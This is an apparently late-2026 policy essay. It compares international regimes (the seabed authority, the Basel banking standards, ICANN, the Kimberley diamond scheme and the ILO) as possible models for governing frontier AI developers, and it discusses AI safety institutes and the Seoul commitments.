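The sponsoring state also does not have to pay what the contractor cannot, as long as the state has met its own obligations. In that case, if a mining accident caused $300 million of damage and the contractor and its insurers could pay only $100 million, nobody would have to pay the other $200 million. The Chamber suggested that a trust fund could cover such gaps.

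The judges held rich and poor sponsors to the same standard, except where the rules expressly allow for a state's capabilities. They did not want companies from rich countries to set up subsidiaries in poorer ones in the hope of lighter supervision. But a small government can still lack inspectors, and a sponsor that hopes to earn money from a mine has a reason to supervise it loosely. These are reasons to expect weak supervision from Nauru and Tonga, but they don't show that either state has supervised badly. Commercial mining has not begun, so neither has yet faced the hardest part of supervising it.

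### The Metals Company turns to Washington

NORI received its exploration contract in 2011 and TOML in 2012, each for about 75,000 square kilometres, according to Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority*. To mine, they needed the Authority's regulations on commercial extraction, often called the mining code, which it has been drafting since 2014.

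On 25 June 2021 Nauru invoked the "two-year rule" to speed up the regulations. Under the 1994 agreement, a state whose company plans to apply for a mining contract can ask the Council to finish the regulations within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the company's plan anyway. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, delegates responded in July 2023 by moving the target for the regulations to July 2025. They missed that target too.

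On 24 April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up seabed mining. Within days The Metals Company stopped waiting and applied, through its American subsidiary, for permission under the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. Congress passed that law in 1980 as a temporary measure until governments finished negotiating the Convention. According to the Solicitors Journal, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the licensing system, had issued no new exploration licence since 1984 and had never issued a permit for commercial mining.

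The United States can offer these licences because it never joined the Convention. For the same reason, it holds none of the 31 exploration contracts the Authority has granted, as the law firm Steptoe notes, while China has five. Only American citizens and companies can apply under the 1980 law, but this includes US-registered subsidiaries of foreign companies. A Canadian company could therefore deal with the Authority through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga, and with NOAA through a subsidiary in the United States.

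The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that in January 2026 NOAA began to accept a single application for both exploration and mining. The Metals Company filed one the next day and expanded its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres. Part of that area overlaps the sites that NORI and TOML hold under contract with the Authority. Three other companies have applied to explore the same zone under American law.

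NOAA expects to decide by mid-December whether to certify The Metals Company's application, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Certification would not yet allow mining. An environmental impact statement and another round of public comments would follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026). The company had hoped to finish the process by the end of March 2027, which now looks optimistic.

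The company is therefore still under state control after going to Washington, but under a different licensing authority that is more willing to approve its plans. Nauru and Tonga have no formal part in the American decision, although they spent years sponsoring the company's work in the same region.

### The Authority's response

The Authority opened an inquiry into whether NORI and TOML had broken their contracts, which require them to comply with the Convention. Both companies took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. In July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to follow due process and tell the companies enough about the inquiry to let them respond, according to The Metals Company's *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). This is the winning side's account. The orders are temporary, and the Chamber has not yet decided the cases.

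Even so, a private company obtained a court order against an international regulator. Anthropic could not easily have obtained one against the Commerce Department when the department stopped it from supplying Fable 5. The seabed contractors had contracts that a court could enforce. A frontier developer might well prefer an international licence on those terms to a national one that a minister could suspend overnight.

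Later in July the Authority extended NORI's exploration contract, as Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal* reports. Greenpeace called this a reward for a company that disregards international law, in a statement carried by the Czech environmental site Ekolist.cz (*Greenpeace*). But the Authority may have had little choice. Under the 1994 agreement it must grant an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to keep to its plan but circumstances beyond its control have prevented it from getting ready to mine. The Authority's failure to finish the mining code gave NORI plausible grounds for an extension.

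The mining code is unfinished. RIFS says negotiations will continue into 2027, and the Authority has not authorised any commercial mining. Greenpeace counts 46 states in favour of a moratorium, out of 171 members plus the European Union.

Member states still have some power over what the company could do with nodules mined under an American permit. Under Article 137, they must not recognise rights in minerals that anyone acquires outside Part XI, so a member that let such nodules into its smelters would probably break the Convention. The company is still looking for processing plants, overseas or in the United States. In *Mining without rules*, an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Braw (2026) questions whether insurers and companies outside the United States would take part. If they refused, an American permit would be worth much less.

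### What would carry over to AI

A similar treaty for AI would require a developer to find a sponsoring government and sign a contract with an international agency before training a model above some threshold. The developer would own the model, employ the staff and keep most of the revenue. The agency would issue licenses, and the sponsor would have to set rules and monitor the company, but neither would need custody of the weights.

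| Seabed rule | Possible AI version | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with the Authority | Agency contract for each large training run | Data centres are on national territory |
| Sponsoring state | The government where the developer is registered | Developers could choose a lenient one |
| Reserved site | An equal share of computing time for poorer countries | Chips cost far more to give away than an unmined site |
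| The Enterprise | A joint laboratory alongside private ones | It needs guaranteed money and chips |
| Two-year rule | Automatic approval if the agency is late | Delay could let a dangerous run through |

The Authority's legal position would be hard to reproduce for AI. It can require a contract because no state owns the Area, so a government that recognises the Authority gives up no territory of its own. Frontier models are trained in data centres on national territory, in places such as Texas and Beijing. An international agency could license that training only if the United States and China gave it a power that each could exercise alone.

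Sponsorship is easier to copy, but its weakness would probably be worse in AI. A mining company has to go to a particular piece of seabed, but a developer can register a subsidiary in one country and rent chips in another. The sponsoring state would need specialists who could judge a frontier model. Very few governments employ many, so the others would have to rely on what the developer told them.

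The Convention has a partial safeguard against this. If another state or its nationals effectively control an applicant, that state must sponsor it too. In practice, the Authority has generally accepted the sponsorship of the country where the applicant is registered, so Canada did not have to sponsor NORI or TOML. An AI treaty could require sponsorship from the parent company's home state and from every state that hosts the chips. It could also have the agency inspect the data centres itself, so it would rely less on the sponsors.

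Good sponsorship would not stop a firm from leaving for a country outside the treaty. Nearly every state has joined the Convention, but The Metals Company could still turn to the United States, which has not. The United States already had a seabed mining law, a government that wanted the minerals and a large market. It also has most of the frontier AI developers, so if it stayed out of an AI treaty, they would not need to move.

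If the United States and China both joined an AI treaty, developers would find it much harder to leave. A developer would have to find a non-member with enough electricity and advanced chips for frontier training, and members could refuse to export the chips. Members of the seabed authority cannot withhold nodules in the same way, because the nodules already lie outside their territory. They can only make the minerals harder to insure, process and sell.

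Governments might be tempted to weaken an AI agency or a joint laboratory to get the United States to join. The Enterprise is a discouraging precedent, since the 1994 agreement took away its funding and its claim on private technology, and the United States still stayed out. The agreement brought in other industrial countries, but in AI they could not make up for the United States staying out.

Negotiating AI rules as slowly as the seabed rules would also be a serious problem. After 12 years of drafting, miners have lost time and money, but the nodules are still there. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so rules that took 12 years would take effect after the systems they were meant to govern had been released. A treaty would have to specify whether training could go ahead before the agency finished its rules. If it could, developers and their governments would gain from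 delaying the talks. If it could not, any group of states able to hold up the rules could keep every private developer out of frontier work without voting for a ban.

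## Could a network of national regulators do the work of a treaty?

A network of national regulators could set common rules for frontier developers while governments were still negotiating a treaty, or instead of one. No treaty sets how much capital a bank must hold, yet regulators in most large economies apply similar minimums because they agreed on them through a committee in Basel, Switzerland. Seabed mining, by contrast, has a treaty but no finished rules for commercial mines.

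### How the Basel Committee works

The central bank governors of the main Western economies and Japan set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank, Herstatt, left foreign banks with heavy losses on currency trades. The committee now has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or banking supervisors, according to *International organizations*, a page from the Polish financial regulator, KNF. Those jurisdictions include rivals such as the United States, China and Russia.

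Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, its decisions "do not have legal force". Members generally meet three times a year and decide by consensus, so no member can be outvoted. Each sends an official senior enough to commit their own institution. The committee must consult the public on every draft standard, normally for 90 days, and it asks a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision to endorse major decisions. Members promise to put the standards into their domestic rules by a deadline and to let the committee review the result. The standards are minimums, so any member may adopt stricter rules.

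The charter is not a treaty either, as *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance* explains, and the committee has no legal personality. A regulator that ignored a standard would break a promise to its colleagues but not international law. The standards have force because of the power each regulator already has at home. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies publish a draft rule, take comments and issue a final version that binds banks, usually without a new act of Congress. The EU passes its capital rules as legislation, which gives the European Parliament a say.

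Reviewers from other member countries then compare the domestic rules with the Basel text and publish a grade. In 2014 they rated the EU "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest of four grades, partly because it exempted banks from holding capital against certain risks in their derivatives trades with companies. The EU kept the exemption, and the committee could not penalize it.

### The 4.5 per cent rule

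The best-known Basel standard requires a bank's top-quality capital to equal at least 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. This capital is mostly money from ordinary shareholders plus profits the bank has kept, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Because assets are weighted by risk, a bank must hold more of this capital against risky loans than against safe ones.

Take an invented American bank with $190 million of deposits and $10 million of top-quality capital. It has put the money into three kinds of asset:

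| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and US government bonds | $20 million | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $100 million | 50% | $50 million |
| Business loans | $80 million | 100% | $80 million |
| Total | $200 million | | $130 million |

The bank needs 4.5 per cent of $130 million, or $5.85 million. It has $10 million, a ratio of 7.7 per cent. That is also enough to cover the extra 2.5 per cent buffer in the Basel standards. A bank that falls short of the buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

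Now suppose that business customers default on $6 million of loans and the bank recovers nothing. Its capital falls to $4 million and its risk-weighted assets to $124 million, so the ratio is 3.2 per cent. To get back to 4.5 per cent, the owners can put in about $1.6 million or the bank can shrink, which is painful because it would have to shed about $35 million of business loans.

If the bank lost another $1 million, its capital would be about 1.6 per cent of its total assets. An act of Congress, not a Basel rule, normally requires American regulators to close a bank within 90 days once that figure drops to 2 per cent.

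### Who controls a bank?

Regulators license banks, set rules for them, monitor them and can send examiners to inspect their books. Since the second Basel package of 2004, many large banks have been able to use their own statistical models to estimate the risk of their loans, but only with their supervisor's approval. A bank's directors still choose its customers and prices, and its shareholders keep the profits.

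Many of these powers are older than the committee. American regulators could license and close banks long before 1974. Their authority over capital was less secure. In 1983 a federal appeals court set aside an order for a small Texas bank to hold more capital, and Congress responded that year with a law that let regulators set minimums. The first Basel standard followed in 1988. The network therefore mostly made the rules more alike and pressed slower countries to adopt them. This increased state control over banks, particularly in countries that had no comparable minimum, but it relied on powers that legislatures had granted.

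It also changed who makes decisions inside the state. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024) describes a view that authority over international rules has moved from governments dealing directly with each other to supranational, transnational and subnational bodies. Banking fits this view only partly, because public officials still write the rules. But those officials are supervisors rather than diplomats, and a parliament may first hear of a standard after it has been agreed.

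Some banks came under state ownership during the 2008 financial crisis. Britain nationalised the mortgage lender Northern Rock and took more than four-fifths of the Royal Bank of Scotland, while the US Treasury bought shares in hundreds of banks. Basel did not require this. Governments stepped in because the banks were running out of money and their collapse would have hurt everyone else.

The network does share some blame for the banks' weakness. In June 2007 Northern Rock's supervisor approved its risk models under the second Basel package. The models implied that the bank had capital to spare, and it announced a bigger dividend. Less than three months later it needed emergency loans from the Bank of England because it had relied on short-term borrowing from markets that had frozen. Basel's minimums did not then cover that danger. A lax standard can evidently lead to more state control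 in the end than a strict one if the state has to rescue the firms.

### One package, nine years

The committee finished the last part of Basel III, its post-crisis reforms, in 2017. The United States still has no final rule to implement it. The first American draft, in July 2023, would have raised capital requirements for the affected companies by 16 per cent overall, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). After fierce opposition from banks, officials floated a version in 2024 with a 9 per cent rise for the largest banks.

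In March 2026 the agencies started again with a new draft. It would cut the capital requirement for the biggest banks by up to 4.8 per cent, regional banks by 5.2 per cent and community banks by 7.8 per cent, according to Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements*. The biggest banks now calculate their requirement twice, once with standard weights and once with their own models, and must meet the stricter result. Under the draft, they would calculate it once, by a standard method. The Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the final rules by the end of the year (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

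Lower US capital requirements would not necessarily breach the Basel standard. The 2023 US draft went further than Basel required, and Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes the new one as closer to the international text. A country that starts out stricter than the minimum can relax its rules and still comply. The delay is much harder to excuse. Kevin Warsh, the Federal Reserve's chairman, supports international coordination but told Congress in July that "the Basel endgame is not America's endgame", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Warsh* (2026). If Basel were a treaty, that remark could have signalled a breach, but its standards are not legally binding.

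Banks have influenced the American rules. *Lazít a Fed* (2026), from the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, calls the March draft a significant victory for an industry that had lobbied hard. The banks still want changes, for example to how the rules treat unused credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time. The draft would count 10 per cent of each unused line as an exposure, so $1,000 of unused credit on a card would count as $100. Banks argue that they can cancel the line, but regulators doubt that they would do so in a crisis.

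A dispute like that is ordinary lobbying, but in a lawsuit, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tighter financial regulation, accuses Bowman of secretly meeting the heads of Wall Street banks to manipulate the rules. The Federal Reserve has asked the judge to dismiss the suit as premature because the rules are not final (Perera, 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). No court has ruled on the allegation.

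Another weakness is that most countries have no seat on the committee, though it consults some of their regulators. Many of these countries adopt its standards anyway, partly because a bank from a country with a poor reputation for supervision may struggle to open branches abroad or borrow cheaply. That pressure helps the network, but it leaves countries applying rules they had little part in writing.

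### The AI institutes

AI also has a network, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU founded it in November 2024. China is not a member. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "safety" from the name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

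The members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compare ways of testing models. In their first joint exercise, in 2024, several institutes tested the same Meta model to see where their methods gave different results. The network's founding mission statement lists "technical alignment" on research, testing and guidance as a goal. This work is useful. Capital rules needed something similar, because supervisors cannot agree on a minimum until they agree on how to measure capital. But the network has not agreed on a rule that any developer must follow.

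| | Basel Committee | AI network |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions | Institutes and offices from nine countries and the EU |
| China | Member | Not a member |
| Output | Minimum standards for banks | Shared testing methods and joint tests |
| Members' powers over firms | License, inspect, fine and close | Mostly none; the EU can fine and order withdrawal |
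| Review of members' rules | Yes, with published grades | No |

The British and American bodies matter most because of their expertise and, in the American case, because of where the developers are. Neither supervises developers. Britain's AI Security Institute "lacks direct regulatory powers", according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, and tests models with developers' permission. It still has some influence. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the institute and none found by its American counterpart.

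The British government now wants the institute to help write rules. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the institute will prepare the standards promised before this month's G20 summit in Miami and offer its expertise to other countries. Britain and Canada also agreed in October to work on compatible AI security standards, so that each could recognise practices the other accepted, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. They may exchange staff and coordinate evaluations. None of this would give the institute legal power over Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters nearby.

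The Biden administration created the American body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the Commerce Department's standards agency. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) this autumn. Its job is to evaluate models and help develop technical standards. It takes part in the administration's system for testing models before release, but according to Transformer, neither the government nor developers are legally required to heed it. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with little effect on the decision.

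Congress has given CAISI $10 million a year for three years running, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about 2 per cent of the Oxford Martin blueprint's estimate of the cost of a single leading training run in 2025. Estimates of the British institute's budget range from nearly six to about eight times CAISI's. A bill that the House science committee approved unanimously would make CAISI permanent and give it $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. In MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, he describes its evaluations as a toolbox for the regulators of particular industries, so he does not seem to want it to supervise developers itself.

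Its independence is also in doubt. The White House removed a new director in April after four days, his successor resigned within months, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Officials there have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Supporters of the change hope it will bring the centre more money and attention. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass developers. Either way, foreign regulators would have trouble relying on assessments that the centre cannot publish.

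The EU is the exception among the members because its AI Office is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. If the ten members agreed on a testing standard, the Commission could probably build much of it into its enforcement of the Act. CAISSI could only publish the standard and hope that firms adopted it voluntarily.

### Who wants a Basel for AI?

Few people have proposed copying the Basel Committee itself. The closest proposal came in 2023, when the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested a "Geotechnology Stability Board" in *Foreign Affairs*. They modeled it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 set up in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators and whose members include the Basel Committee.

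Burnham hopes to use Gordon Brown's model, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of a Politico article. Brown led Britain's last G20 presidency and rallied the rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Burnham wants those countries to agree common AI standards, in his Manchester Compact, by November 2027. He will probably avoid any substantial move in Miami and begin with private talks, according to the same article. One person familiar with the plan described it as something close to a "coalition of the willing".

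*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a working paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes a broader case for informal cooperation. It argues that treaties are too slow for many AI problems, so early progress will depend on non-binding agreements among several overlapping bodies, and some of those agreements may later become law. It also concedes that countries unhappy with one body can go to another or start their own. The Metals Company did much the same when it turned from the seabed authority to the US government.

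The American government is pushing the other way. In September all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed its proposed Carolina Principles, which are non-binding. The principles call on governments to regulate AI sector by sector and avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. G20 leaders are due to adopt them formally at the Miami summit, for which Britain is also preparing its standards. A country could follow both the principles and the British standards by giving an existing agency more power. But the principles make a network of dedicated AI supervisors less likely, because most countries would first have to create one.

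### Where a network would fall short

A network can spread a rule quickly only if its members already have the power to impose one. The Federal Reserve did not need Congress's permission each time the Basel Committee changed a risk weight. CAISSI and the British institute would each need a statute before they could require any test. Passing that statute would accomplish most of the shift in control from developers to the state. The network would then help decide what the state demanded and make it harder for one country to demand much less than the others.

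A network of national regulators could be enough for safety tests, incident reports and the security of model weights. Developers sell across borders, so they have some interest in facing one set of tests instead of ten. The regulators could start with a crude common measure and refine it, as bank regulators did with risk weights. They could also update the standards as the science changed, without a round of ratification.

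They would also need a sanction, most likely the denial of market access. The year before the 1988 standard, Britain and the United States agreed on a joint approach to bank capital, and foreign banks had good reason to fear that London and New York would apply it to them. The EU could put similar pressure on AI developers today, but not over models they keep in-house.

A cap on training would be much harder to leave to a network. Basel's reviewers grade a country's rules but do not search its banks for hidden losses. If Washington and Beijing agreed to stop training above some level, each would want to know whether a particular data centre was breaking the limit that month, and it could not learn this from a grade for the other's regulations. Delay would matter more too. When the United States takes nine years to adopt a capital rule, other countries object and their banks complain about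 unfair competition, but neither government would wait nine years for the other to adopt a training cap.

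## Could firms and civil society share the rule-making with states?

Some international schemes, known as multi-stakeholder regimes, give companies and campaign groups a formal part in making the rules, alongside governments or in place of them. Banks, by contrast, lobby the officials who write the Basel standards but have no seat on the committee. Governments mostly advise in ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and numbers. The Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, leaves decisions to governments and gives companies and campaigners an advisory role. If something like ICANN could govern frontier AI, developers might accept common rules without any state gaining control over them.

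### How ICANN makes a rule

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit company in California, manages the list of top-level domains, such as .com and .shop, and allocates blocks of the numbers that computers use to find one another. ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) disclaim any "governmentally authorized regulatory authority" and largely bar it from regulating what websites contain. They also require the private sector to lead policy-making, but define that sector to include civil society, engineers, academics and ordinary users.

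Rules for generic domains like .com come from a council in which governments have no votes. Its 20 voting members sit in two houses. The smaller house has three members from the registries, which each run one or more top-level domains; three from the registrars, which sell individual web addresses to the public; and one picked by a nominating committee. The larger house has six members from commercial users, six from non-commercial users and one picked by the same committee.

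A new duty on registries and registrars normally needs the votes of two-thirds of each house, or three-quarters of one and a majority of the other. Either way, at least four of the smaller house's seven members must vote for it, so four of the six company representatives there can block it. A policy with this much support goes to ICANN's board, which must adopt it unless more than two-thirds of the directors vote against it.

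ICANN then applies its policies to companies through contracts. Anyone who wants to run a generic domain must sign one, and section 2.2 of ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026) commits the registry to follow future policies, as long as ICANN adopts them properly and they stay within a set list of topics. ICANN also audits registries. Its latest audit covered 21 top-level domains and took a year, according to CADE's *ICANN releases January 2026 audit report on gTLD registry compliance* (2026). ICANN can end the contract of a registry that breaks the terms or stops paying its fees.

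ICANN, a private body, does its licensing and monitoring through contracts that also bind it. It has much less power over national domains such as .uk and .cn. Its policies there apply only to managers who have joined the relevant part of ICANN, and national law overrides those policies.

### What governments can do at ICANN

Any national government can join ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee, which may advise the board on anything that affects public policy. The board must consider the advice and explain any decision that departs from it. If no committee member formally objects to the advice, the board needs at least 60 per cent of its votes to reject it. That means ten of the 16 voting directors, one more than an ordinary policy decision needs.

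The committee has more influence than that suggests, because after rejecting unanimous advice the board must try in good faith to reach a compromise with the governments. This takes time and makes a refusal awkward. BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* describes this as a veto that works through pressure rather than law. It cites the board's 2011 approval of .xxx, a domain for pornography, as proof that the board can refuse governments.

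Amazon's application for the .amazon domain shows how governments can put pressure on ICANN even though they can only advise it. Brazil and Peru, which share the river's basin, objected, and ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee advised against the application in 2013. The board rejected it the next year. In 2017 an independent panel found that the board had deferred to the governments without judging the merits for itself, and Amazon eventually got the domain despite their objections.

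### How Washington gave up its role

For years, ICANN did part of its work under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. This gave the US government more influence over ICANN than other governments had, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance*. Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, the master file of top-level domains, also needed NTIA's authorisation for every change to it.

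In March 2014, NTIA announced that it would hand its role to the internet community. Other governments had long resented American oversight, and Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance had made it harder to defend. NTIA ruled out in advance any plan to replace it with another government or an intergovernmental body. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal court in Texas refused to block it, as NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016) records. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, though the United States kept its seat on the advisory committee. Later that month, NTIA stopped requiring Verisign to seek its approval, according to its *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016).

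In this case the United States gave up something close to a licensing power, and no other state received it. But the US government had used that power mainly to approve routine changes, so it lost little. ICANN also remains a California corporation, subject to American courts and sanctions law.

### How the Kimberley Process works

In the 1990s, rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone paid for their wars with diamonds. South Africa called a meeting in the mining town of Kimberley in May 2000, and governments negotiated with the diamond industry and campaign groups present. The scheme they agreed on, the Kimberley Process, began on 1 January 2003, according to IMPACT's *A Guide to the Kimberly Process* (2013). It now has 60 participants representing 86 countries, because the EU counts as one, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process Meeting in India to focus on sustainable natural diamond trade* (2026).

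A dealer in Botswana who wants to send rough diamonds to Antwerp needs a certificate from the Botswanan authorities confirming that the stones are not conflict diamonds. The parcel travels in a sealed container, and Belgian officials check it against the certificate. They must refuse a parcel that has none. Before 2003, UN sanctions already barred rough diamonds from Angola and Sierra Leone unless they had a government certificate of origin. The Kimberley Process extended this licensing to most of the world's rough diamond trade, and governments apply it to each shipment. Mining companies still own their mines, choose their customers and keep their profits.

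The *Kimberley Process Certification Scheme* (2008), the text governments agreed on, is not a treaty. Participants only "recommend" its provisions, and each one "should" ensure that a certificate accompanies every shipment. National law makes the provisions binding, as it does with the Basel standards. The EU passed a regulation (reproduced on EUR-Lex), and the United States passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act in 2003.

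The trade ban gave governments a reason to join the scheme and comply with it. Participants may not trade rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme, and nearly all the main cutting and trading centres are in participating countries. A government that stayed out would therefore have shut its own miners out of the market. The Republic of Congo lost that access in 2004, when the scheme removed it for exporting far more diamonds than it could account for, and returned in 2007 after fixing its controls. Members also obtained a waiver from the World Trade Organization in case the ban broke its rules against discrimination.

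The diamond industry had its own reasons to cooperate, as buyers of engagement rings were beginning to associate diamonds with massacres. A similar association with napalm had once damaged the reputation of chemical companies. The World Diamond Council, which represents the trade, also set up a system of warranties in 2002 to complement the certificates, according to The Indian Express' *What are ‘blood diamonds’ and why does the Kimberley Process matter?* (2026).

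### Why Global Witness left

The diamond trade and campaign groups take part as observers. They can speak, sit on working groups and join visits to check a country's controls, but governments make the decisions by consensus, so any one government can block a change.

Global Witness, a campaign group that exposed the trade in conflict diamonds in the 1990s, left the Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, in December 2011. A month earlier the scheme had agreed to let Zimbabwe export diamonds from its Marange fields, where soldiers had killed about 200 people in 2008. The scheme defined conflict diamonds as stones that rebels use to finance wars against legitimate governments, so killings by a government's own army did not count. Global Witness also objected to the scheme's weak response to smuggling from Ivory Coast and to Venezuela's failure to follow the rules. IMPACT, which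 helped to found the scheme, left in 2017. Observers can do little more than threaten to leave, and neither departure changed the definition.

The Kimberley Process's definition of conflict diamonds is still in dispute. In November 2025, Western governments tried to extend it to cover state forces. Many African producers objected that this would politicise the scheme and undermine their sovereignty, and a five-day meeting in Dubai ended in deadlock, according to IDEX Online's *WDC Chief*. On 30 November 2026, the World Diamond Council's president, Ronnie VanderLinden, told the next annual meeting, in New Delhi, that it needed "a decision on two words". That meeting runs until 4 December, according to IANS's *India bolsters ties with diamond-producing countries* (2026).

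Russia, one of the biggest producers, participates in the Kimberley Process, so it would have to agree to any definition of conflict diamonds that covered those financing its war in Ukraine. The G7 countries banned Russian diamonds themselves from January 2024 without waiting for that agreement. The industry is asking for a decision that governments are holding up, so firms are not the main obstacle to stricter rules in the Kimberley Process.

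### Does AI have a chokepoint?

ICANN's power comes from a shared list called the root zone. Computers look up web addresses through servers that all use this list, so a domain missing from it is invisible to almost everyone. Anybody can publish a rival list, but hardly anyone would use it. The Kimberley Process has no such list and gets its power from customs officers who can turn a parcel away.

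An AI model would keep working, and customers could keep paying for it, even if an international body removed its developer from a register. An ICANN for AI would therefore need another way to stop a banned model from working or being sold.

In *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, Bayer (2025) argues that international bodies work best when they control a physical or technical bottleneck, and that ICANN is the only multi-stakeholder body with real power of this kind. She thinks data and algorithms are too easy to copy to serve as one, and worries that restrictions on chips or training would create a black market. She therefore proposes an artificial bottleneck. Providers of APIs for advanced AI would sign a contract with a new global organisation and enforce its basic standards on their users. Anyone who broke the standards could lose access, though enforcement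 could stay with member states.

| Possible chokepoint | Who holds it now | What would get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | A few companies, including Nvidia, TSMC and the Dutch toolmaker ASML, under their governments' export controls | Chips already sold, and smuggled ones |
| Cloud computing | Mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Developers with their own data centres |
| APIs | The developers | Models in use only inside the company, and published weights |

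Like the EU's AI Act, Bayer's plan would not cover models that a developer keeps in-house. She concedes that a very capable system could do harm by acting through people, even without an API. Her plan also relies on states to create the bottleneck, since a developer would have no reason to sign the contract if it could lawfully offer an API without it.

Chips are a better candidate. Belfield's idea of a digital certificate that chips must renew to keep working at full speed would be the nearest equivalent of the internet's root zone, because a data centre without the certificate would slow down wherever it was. In principle, a non-profit body could issue the certificates, with developers, governments and civil society on its council. But only governments could make manufacturers build such chips, and the US government would have to give up a means of influence that it actively uses, which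 would be much harder than giving up the root zone was.

ICANN also keeps its role partly by refusing to take sides. When Ukraine asked it to remove .ru from the root zone after Russia's 2022 invasion, ICANN declined. An AI body could not be neutral in that way, because its purpose would be to stop some developers from doing what they wanted.

The Kimberley scheme is easier to copy, at least for hardware. Chips, like diamonds, are small, valuable and physical, so a certificate could travel with each shipment, and members could refuse to sell to countries outside the scheme. Such a scheme would not work for models, because a developer can send weights abroad over the internet without going through customs. States would run the chip controls, even if developers had seats in the scheme.

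### Seats for developers

Only states could be parties to an ordinary AI treaty, but a treaty can create a body in which companies vote. The International Labour Organization has worked this way since 1919. Each member country sends four delegates, who vote separately. Two represent the government, one represents employers and one represents workers. A new labour convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Employers have a quarter of the delegates, so they cannot block a convention that every government and worker delegate supports. Each country then decides whether to ratify an adopted convention.

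Bayer would give large AI companies a formal place in her proposed organisation, along with research institutes and civil society groups. Governments could veto the basic ethical standards. She argues that big technology companies are hard to regulate because they hold the infrastructure, computing power and data, and that they can often agree on standards when rival states cannot. I think her stronger argument is that companies already lobby governments in private, and a formal seat would bring some of that into the open.

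*Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* also predicts that companies and civil society groups will be formal members, alongside governments, of some of the overlapping bodies it describes, though it doesn't propose this for every task. Sharing scientific knowledge or agreeing on a testing method needs the developers' help, and giving them a vote on those tasks carries little risk. Letting them vote on limits to their own training runs would carry more.

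### What became of the Seoul commitments

Developers have already tried writing the rules themselves. In May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and Britain hosted in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as China's Zhipu AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to say at what point it would consider the risks from a model intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that point.

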